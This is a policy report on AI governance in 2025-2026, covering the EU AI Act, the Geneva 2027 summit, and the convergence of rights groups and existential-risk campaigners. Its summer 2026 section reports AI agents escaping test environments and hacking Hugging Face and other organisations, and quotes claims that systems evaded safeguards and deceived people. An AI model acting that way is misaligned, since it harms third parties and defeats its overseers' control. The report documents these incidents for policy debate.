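The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The panel has a three-year term. If governments do not renew the Dialogue, campaigners will lose the only global meeting on AI that accreditation entitles them to attend.

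### What binding law covers

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, has separate rules for uses of AI and for the most powerful general models. A few uses have been illegal since February 2025, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work in most cases, and predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. A longer list of "high-risk" uses, similar to the list in the open letter, would remain legal under strict conditions. It covers recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring, access to public benefits and much police work. Companies would have to test such systems, keep records and provide for human oversight.

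Those conditions were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them by 16 months under a package called the Digital Omnibus, although the act's transparency rules took effect on time. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it was also trying to reduce the regulatory burden on business.

The act's duties on general models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which an official code of practice lists as biological and other weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For now, the EU's rules on catastrophic risk apply, while most of its rules on software that sorts job applicants and benefit claimants do not. The official reasons for the delay had nothing to do with extinction, and the bans show that lawmakers had not ignored present-day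 harms, though critics could see the result as a distraction from those harms written into law.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the United States and the EU signed immediately. Parties that ratify it must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects rights, and that people can complain when it seriously affects them. It was written for cases such as a family losing its benefits because software confused two people's records. But the treaty lets each country decide how far to apply its obligations directly to private companies, and it exempts national security. Rights groups opposed both provisions during the negotiations because they leave out much of the use of AI in employment and surveillance that worries these groups.

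Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel for dwelling on the weakness of untested rules instead of building on laws such as these. As an example of the alternative, they cite the United States, where the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, then reversed the decision 18 days later. A government can evidently act quickly against a frontier developer without an AI law, but companies, campaigners and injured people then have no procedure they can predict and use.

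California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to report certain serious incidents. According to Tanner and colleagues, its reporting rules draw partly on the International AI Safety Report, which began at the Bletchley summit. The law deals with catastrophic risks and gives no remedy to someone refused a loan by an AI system.

### Preparing for Geneva

Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, plans to hold the next summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in June 2027, seven weeks after the second UN Dialogue. In June 2025 it saw the summit as a chance to highlight international law and fundamental rights in AI. By August 2026 it had settled on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Its announcement, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva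 AI Summit 2027* (2026), mentions neither human rights nor catastrophic risk. Both could fit under the second priority, and the government has deliberately left room for changes.

In the same announcement, the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former head of the CERN laboratory, to lead the preparations. It estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promised that sponsors' money would not influence the summit's direction, agenda or political results. The promise matters because the government had planned from the start to rely partly on sponsorship. But it would not have satisfied the critics of Bletchley, who objected to the seats and influence companies had, because it does not limit how many executives attend or how often ministers meet them. Publishing each sponsor's name and contribution would at least let outsiders compare the money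 with the programme.

An early consultation on the Geneva AI summit brought together about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society in Zurich on 1 April 2026, and organisers also received 55 written submissions. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), by ICT4Peace, a Geneva foundation that co-hosted the consultation, reports frustration with summits that produce principles without follow-up. Contributors wanted practical tools, such as templates for auditing AI systems, and help for small businesses. They also raised surveillance, military uses and human rights. The organisers concluded that the summit should not attempt a universal treaty, and their summary does not mention loss of control or extinction.

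Rights groups made more demanding requests in May, when Swiss officials co-hosted an online workshop with more than 65 participants from five regions. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) records that every regional group put human rights first. Participants accepted that the summit would discuss long-term frontier risks but wanted it to prioritise near-term harms too, including biometric surveillance, the taking of communities' data without consent, and data centres' use of water and energy. They also asked for travel funding, help with visas, a formal role in setting the agenda, and an explanation of how the organisers had used their advice.

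The Swiss have accepted the general idea of civil-society participation. At the UN Dialogue, Albert Rösti, the minister who had represented Switzerland at Bletchley and Paris, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications is running Road to Geneva, a series of preparatory events open to civil society, and outside groups can list their own events on the summit's website. Campaigners have far more notice than they had in 2023, but they do not have a vote on the agenda, which was the more important request.

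People worried about extreme risks want limits on the most dangerous systems. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including Bengio, called on governments to agree international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, almost six months before the summit. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that a meeting of campaigners, companies and academics in Geneva after the UN Dialogue also raised "a principle of controllability". The Swiss priorities include the word "safe" but no plan to define when a model is too dangerous to release.

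Participants in the May workshop asked for a public register of every summit commitment, with a named person or body responsible, a deadline, and independent checks between summits. This would help both sides. The register would have listed as overdue both the thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul hoped to have ready for Paris and any usage data that a company promised in New Delhi and failed to publish. The Swiss could start it, but the United Arab Emirates, which is due to host in 2028 according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), would have to keep it going.

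## Have rights groups and existential-risk campaigners come to agree?

Rights groups and existential-risk campaigners now agree on much of what governments should do about frontier AI, but not on which dangers matter most. By autumn 2026, organisations from both camps wanted independent testing before release, legal liability for companies and a halt to the most powerful systems. Other critics still thought warnings of extinction mainly helped the companies that issued them.

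| Statement | Date | Who backed it | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations | International limits on AI by the end of 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Scientists, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities, then the public | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it |
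| Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | Unions, religious bodies, child-safety groups and existential-risk groups | Human control of AI, limits on corporate power, liability for companies |
| Call for a global moratorium | 29 September 2026 | More than 60 civil-society organisations and experts | A halt to frontier AI until governments meet five conditions |
| Centering Human Rights in AI Governance | 2 October 2026 | 80 organisations and experts at first, later 84 | Rules based on existing human-rights law |

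### The joint declarations

Fast Company (2025) reports that three organisations coordinated the Global Call for AI Red Lines: the French safety centre CeSIA, The Future Society, which had helped run the consultations before the Paris summit, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The signatories cited concerns from both sides of the Bletchley dispute. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* lists engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, disinformation, the manipulation of children and adults, and systematic violations of human rights.

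The signatories did not say what the red lines should be, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. This made the call easier to sign, because people worried about mass surveillance and people worried about self-copying AI could each imagine their own list. Many of the signatories had signed an earlier, more specific statement that proposed banning AI that copies itself without human help, seeks power, carries out cyber-attacks on its own or deliberately underperforms in tests. Those bans concern advanced systems and would not protect a claimant from a faulty benefits program.

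Many of the 70 organisations that signed work specifically on AI safety, but some press freedom campaigners signed too, including Maria Ressa, the journalist who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. The Nigerian group Media Rights Agenda also signed, as did its director in his own name, according to the group's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* (2025). Another signatory was Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights.

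The signatories wanted the red lines in force, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. In November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking them to draw up a framework for managing AI's risks within the following year, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, organised the Statement on Superintelligence a month after the red lines call. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its preamble gives reasons ranging from people losing their economic value and civil liberties to human extinction, but the 30-word statement itself concerns only systems that do not exist yet. Castanet's *Prince Harry,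 Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* names signatories as different as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the Democratic foreign-policy expert Susan Rice. Robinson signed too, but the organisers were mainly trying to win over the American right, not unions or rights organisations. The Future of Life Institute has since recorded 134,015 signatures.

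The 2023 extinction statement had the same structure, with present-day harms in the accompanying press release and only extinction in the signed sentence. Its publisher, the Center for AI Safety, has kept to this pattern in a 2026 campaign with popular YouTube creators. On its website, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the campaign asks visitors how many scams and deepfakes there will be and how many artists will have to compete with copies of themselves. The statement visitors sign contains only a warning that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it and a call for a global slowdown.

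Campaigners have a tactical reason to write this way, since the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children did more to mobilise people than messages about extinction. They may also care about scams, but slowing the development of new models would do little to stop the scams that criminals already run with existing ones.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration differs because the demands themselves cover present-day harms. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes five pillars:

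1. People must be able to shut down powerful systems. Companies must stop trying to build superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support, and must not build systems that copy themselves or resist being switched off.
2. Technology companies must not accumulate excessive power, and society as a whole should share the prosperity from AI.
3. Companies must not exploit children or replace human relationships. They must test products before release for harms such as an increase in suicidal thoughts, and label AI-generated material.
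4. AI must not have legal personhood, and people must have rights over their data.
5. Companies must answer for the harm their products do, and executives should face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows the logos of 42 endorsing organisations. Three represent unions: the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO. The AFL-CIO itself had signed the open letter against the Bletchley agenda. The existential-risk groups Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI also endorsed the declaration. So did the consumer group Public Citizen and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had estimated how many sexualised images Grok produced. Unions and existential-risk groups had not jointly endorsed a platform like this in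 2023.

The alliance is mostly American, however, and leaves out much of the earlier coalition. None of the five human-rights organisations that led the signatures on the 2023 letter is among the 42. The News International's account of the five pillars also does not mention dismissal by algorithm, biased lending or wrongful loss of benefits. This may reflect the coalition's breadth. It includes the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, and conservative groups would probably sign a demand about children more readily than one about racial discrimination.

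In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute followed the declaration with a day-long Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The National reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, told the meeting that governments had to ban systems too powerful for humans to control. Chip Roy, a Republican from the neighbouring district, spoke about unemployment, the dignity of work and the collection of people's data. The event thus covered both job losses and loss of control, as unions would have wanted at Bletchley. But an existential-risk organisation ran it, and so chose how to balance the two.

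### The alarms of summer 2026

Between the declaration and the assembly, loss of control became less hypothetical. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that in July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests. None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity, but the open letter's word "remote" no longer fitted all loss-of-control risks, because models had already escaped their makers' control and done real damage.

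In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed.

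On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Four days later Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk supported him. Some progressive writers were persuaded that the danger was real. *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, an American outlet that often criticises big business, accepted the warnings without question and asked whether international efforts would come too late.

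The incidents explain only part of the change, because some rights organisations had changed their position earlier. In May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, the Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* listed loss of control, alongside accidents and malicious use, as a way AI could cause large-scale harm. It also said human rights must be "central, not peripheral" to governing AI.

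### The UN rights chief's letter

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has made the fullest official case that the two sets of dangers should be considered together. He began on 7 September, the day before Coxon resigned, by telling the UN Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI and calling for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A week later he sent an open letter to governments and AI developers.

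Türk's letter, which The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reports at length, began with present-day harms that he called "not hypothetical". He cited documented discrimination, automated services that leave marginalised people further behind, surveillance, and disinformation that distorts public debate. He then argued that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had increased the risks. He wrote that recent systems had evaded safeguards and deceived people, and that failures could stop essential services or damage critical infrastructure. "All human rights are at risk," he concluded, including the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security.

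Human-rights law makes this combination natural because it protects both life and privacy, so a rights official does not need separate theories for a pandemic and a wrongful arrest. It also requires governments to prevent foreseeable harm as well as remedy past harm. But it does not settle how a government should divide its time and money between existential risks and present-day harms, and Türk did not try to rank them. Like Kamala Harris in 2023, he used "existential" loosely, writing of existential risks "to every aspect of our lives".

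His demands concentrate on frontier AI more than his list of harms does. He asked the leading companies, most of which are American or Chinese, to do the following:

- monitor their models' behaviour automatically;
- share what they learn from safety incidents;
- carry out human-rights due diligence, meaning regular checks on whether their work harms people's rights;
- limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, until research has made it safe.

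Türk asked these companies' home governments to make human-rights due diligence compulsory. He also wanted them to require independent checks of what AI agents can do, reports of serious incidents, and investigations by a body with full access. These rules would have little effect on a state government that buys welfare software from a small supplier, even though automated welfare is among the harms he described.

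Two of Türk's positions are close to those of the Bletchley critics. He wrote that safety had to mean "actively protecting people, communities, institutions and future generations", not just a reliable product. He also insisted that identifiable humans remain responsible for whatever AI agents do, the concern Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors raised when they criticised the pause letter. He welcomed cooperation among the companies as a first step, but Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) quotes him calling self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient".

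### The call for a moratorium

On 29 September, more than 60 civil-society organisations and experts called for an immediate worldwide halt to frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They included members of IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups. The signatories say they work on digital and labour rights, racial and gender justice, education, the environment and civil liberties, fields that the Bletchley critics also came from.

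The call for a global moratorium, reproduced in full in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), gives more space to present-day harms than to extinction. The signatories take seriously experts' warnings that advanced AI could pose an existential threat, but they report them in one sentence. They then state as fact that AI is already enabling mass fraud, speeding up surveillance and weapons systems, spreading misinformation, eliminating entry-level jobs and concentrating wealth and power, and they treat these harms as ones they have documented themselves.

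They ask governments to ban the development, financing and sale of frontier models and to start negotiating a binding agreement. Companies should stop developing, deploying and selling such models at once, and investors should stop funding them. The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

1. Independent assessors certify advanced models against international safety and human-rights standards before release, and check that people can contain them and shut them down.
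2. Companies publish what they spend on development and on safety, and disclose serious incidents, failed tests and the steps they took in response.
3. Companies have a continuing legal duty to find and prevent harm to people and the environment throughout their supply chains, and both companies and executives face civil and criminal liability.
4. Governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun attempts to contain it.
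5. Governments strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

This goes further than the appeals from people who fear extinction. The 2023 pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence would have left existing chatbots on sale. The rights groups define frontier AI by its potential for severe or widespread harm, so they would stop companies from selling frontier models they have already built. The third condition could also help data labellers and people living near data centres, whom critics from the global south accused both sides of neglecting.

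But most of the software that prompted the 2023 open letter is not frontier AI, so only the fifth condition might cover it, depending on how governments defined a critical sector.

Some of the same organisations were probably involved in both appeals. As evidence of their record, the moratorium call's signatories cite a joint statement on AI in warfare published by Access Now, a leading signatory of the 2023 letter. This suggests shared work but does not prove that Access Now signed the moratorium call. Media Rights Agenda signed the red lines call in 2025 and the moratorium call a year later, so at least one press-freedom group has worked with each camp.

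Opinion among rights organisations has moved further than the call's careful wording suggests. On 30 September the Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' effects on human rights, published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. In 2023 Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had used "apocalypse" for a fantasy that, they argued, distracted people from what companies were doing.

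### Who still suspects hype or regulatory capture?

The signatories of the moratorium call accept the companies' warnings but doubt their good faith. They describe the executives' support for a slowdown as a "significant admission", but complain that companies return to rapid development after every warning while governments keep discussing rules. They also accuse the big companies of fighting binding regulation.

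Public Citizen has a similar position. Common Dreams reports that in the summer of 2026 it criticized AI companies for warning about threats from their own technology. A few months earlier it had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a pause in the race to superintelligence. These positions are consistent, because a group can believe that a product is dangerous and still object when its makers talk as though they were not responsible for the danger.

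Others, like Bender, reject the warnings themselves. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* makes the strongest form of the distraction argument, that fear of "science fiction risks that will never materialize" drains regulators' energy while AI-powered surveillance violates people's rights. The article is undated, so it can't establish what Access Now thought after the July incidents.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, accepts that the incidents happened but disputes that they point to extinction. He attributes them mainly to engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Mark MacCarthy, who studies technology policy at Georgetown University, similarly told The National that the cause was careless design and testing rather than improvements in AI's abilities. This explanation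 is reasonable for a model that escaped a poorly sealed test environment. But more capable models need better-sealed environments, so the attacks may have required both careless testing and growing ability.

MacCarthy's remedies are nevertheless close to those of the people he disagrees with. He wants the government to require safety testing before and after release, and to hold companies liable for harm their models cause, even during tests. He opposes blanket mandates and vague, non-binding agreements to slow down, which he thinks could do more harm than good.

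Opponents of regulation now make most of the accusations of regulatory capture. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, compared the AI companies' requests for guardrails to AT&T's request for regulation in 1913, which he said won it a 70-year monopoly. Donald Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need, accused people who voice such fears of having a "God complex". Rights groups reject Chilson's conclusion that governments should therefore hold back from regulating.

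His comparison shows a weakness in the executives' proposal. A slowdown that stopped new models but allowed sales of existing ones would protect the leading companies, because nobody could overtake them. The rights groups' moratorium largely avoids this problem because those companies would lose sales as well.

Some organisations in the global south have focused on corporate domination of AI without campaigning against talk of extinction. CADE (2026), a digital rights project, reports that the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions with 71 member organisations between them, wrote to the UN Global Dialogue in July. They argued that AI had strengthened "neocolonial structures of development" and that a handful of American and Chinese corporations dominated AI. A treaty that kept superintelligence under those corporations' control would not solve what the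 coalitions see as the main problem.

### Who met the companies in September 2026?

The complaint about who attends applied to September's meetings much as it had to Bletchley. King Charles convened AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September. Stan (2026), in *We will not lose control of our destiny*, reports that about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers took part, including representatives of Nvidia, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That description does not include unions or rights groups, though it may be incomplete. The king asked for reassurance that humanity would not lose control of its destiny, and the participants considered whether shared principles could guide the use of AI. The executives made no public commitments.

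On 23 September Altman and Amodei both supported international safeguards at a UN Security Council session that France had convened. Two days later scientists, legislators and civil-society groups met at an AI Safety Connect conference on the sidelines of the General Assembly. El Cronista's *UN* reports that they demanded inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms. People who fear loss of control were now asking for tougher rules at a side event, while executives had addressed governments at the Security Council. Unions and rights groups had been in a similar position in 2023.

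The White House made its agreement with companies alone. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump on 29 September, the day rights groups called for a moratorium. CNA describes the accord as a set of voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement mechanism. In early December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Auditors would meet one demand both camps share, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has more influence over the result than one facing a public inspector.

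The leaders of Finland and Norway tried a broader approach on 21 September, launching a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that 22 leaders have endorsed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders want compulsory testing, independent evaluation and possibly a new institution under the United Nations. The call is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the endorsers.

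The UN and the government of Barbados also held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November, attended by civil society, scientists and companies. The organisers did not intend to adopt binding rules. According to them, rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, compared with six in low-income countries.

### Shared remedies, different priorities

Jason Pielemeier, who directs the Global Network Initiative, compared four statements from July to October 2026 in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026). They were "Pacing the Frontier", which by then had 1,386 signatories from AI companies, two letters about independent evaluation, and "Centering Human Rights in AI Governance", which his organisation helped to produce. All four support independent oversight and respond to the speed of AI development. But Pielemeier found that few people had signed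 more than one, and that the organisers worked separately and had different priorities. His comparison leaves out the moratorium call and the declarations by existential-risk groups, so it is better evidence about professional networks than about the two camps of 2023.

He helped to produce the Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter*. Its signatories welcome the new fears raised by company leaders and employees, provided these reinforce concern about the harms that campaigners have documented for years rather than displace it. Those harms include biased outputs, the exploitation of data workers, surveillance and unlawful military uses. This is a milder form of the distraction argument, because it treats displacement as a danger to guard against, not as an inevitable result of discussing existential risk.

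Some prominent people from both camps have endorsed the same broad view of safety. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, published *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a joint call for governments to widen AI safety to cover social, political and economic effects. Bengio and Stuart Russell, who warn of loss of control, signed it alongside two of the Bletchley critics, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake. It lists weapons, surveillance, discrimination and the environment as urgent matters and mentions biological, chemical and nuclear risks that "could be catastrophic", but it does not mention extinction.

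The sharpest practical disagreement is about institutions. The moratorium call's signatories want a binding international agreement. In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI that can carry out cyber-attacks. The 80 endorsers of the rights letter reject a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator in favour of several overlapping initiatives, and want the Geneva summit to hold governments and companies to existing promises. They also warn that rushing could keep the public out of lawmaking and lead to regulatory capture or government abuse of power. Rights groups therefore disagree with each other on this, as well as with people who fear extinction.

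A remedy both camps support can also cover different harms depending on who designs it. The 400 scientists want a register of significant security incidents that governments would eventually make public. Türk wants companies to report serious incidents involving AI agents, and the moratorium's signatories want them to disclose serious incidents and failed tests. All three proposals would cover a model that broke out of its test environment. If a face-scanning app kept an Indian mother from her food rations, the first two proposals would not cover her case, and the third would do so only if the app's maker counted as a frontier AI company.
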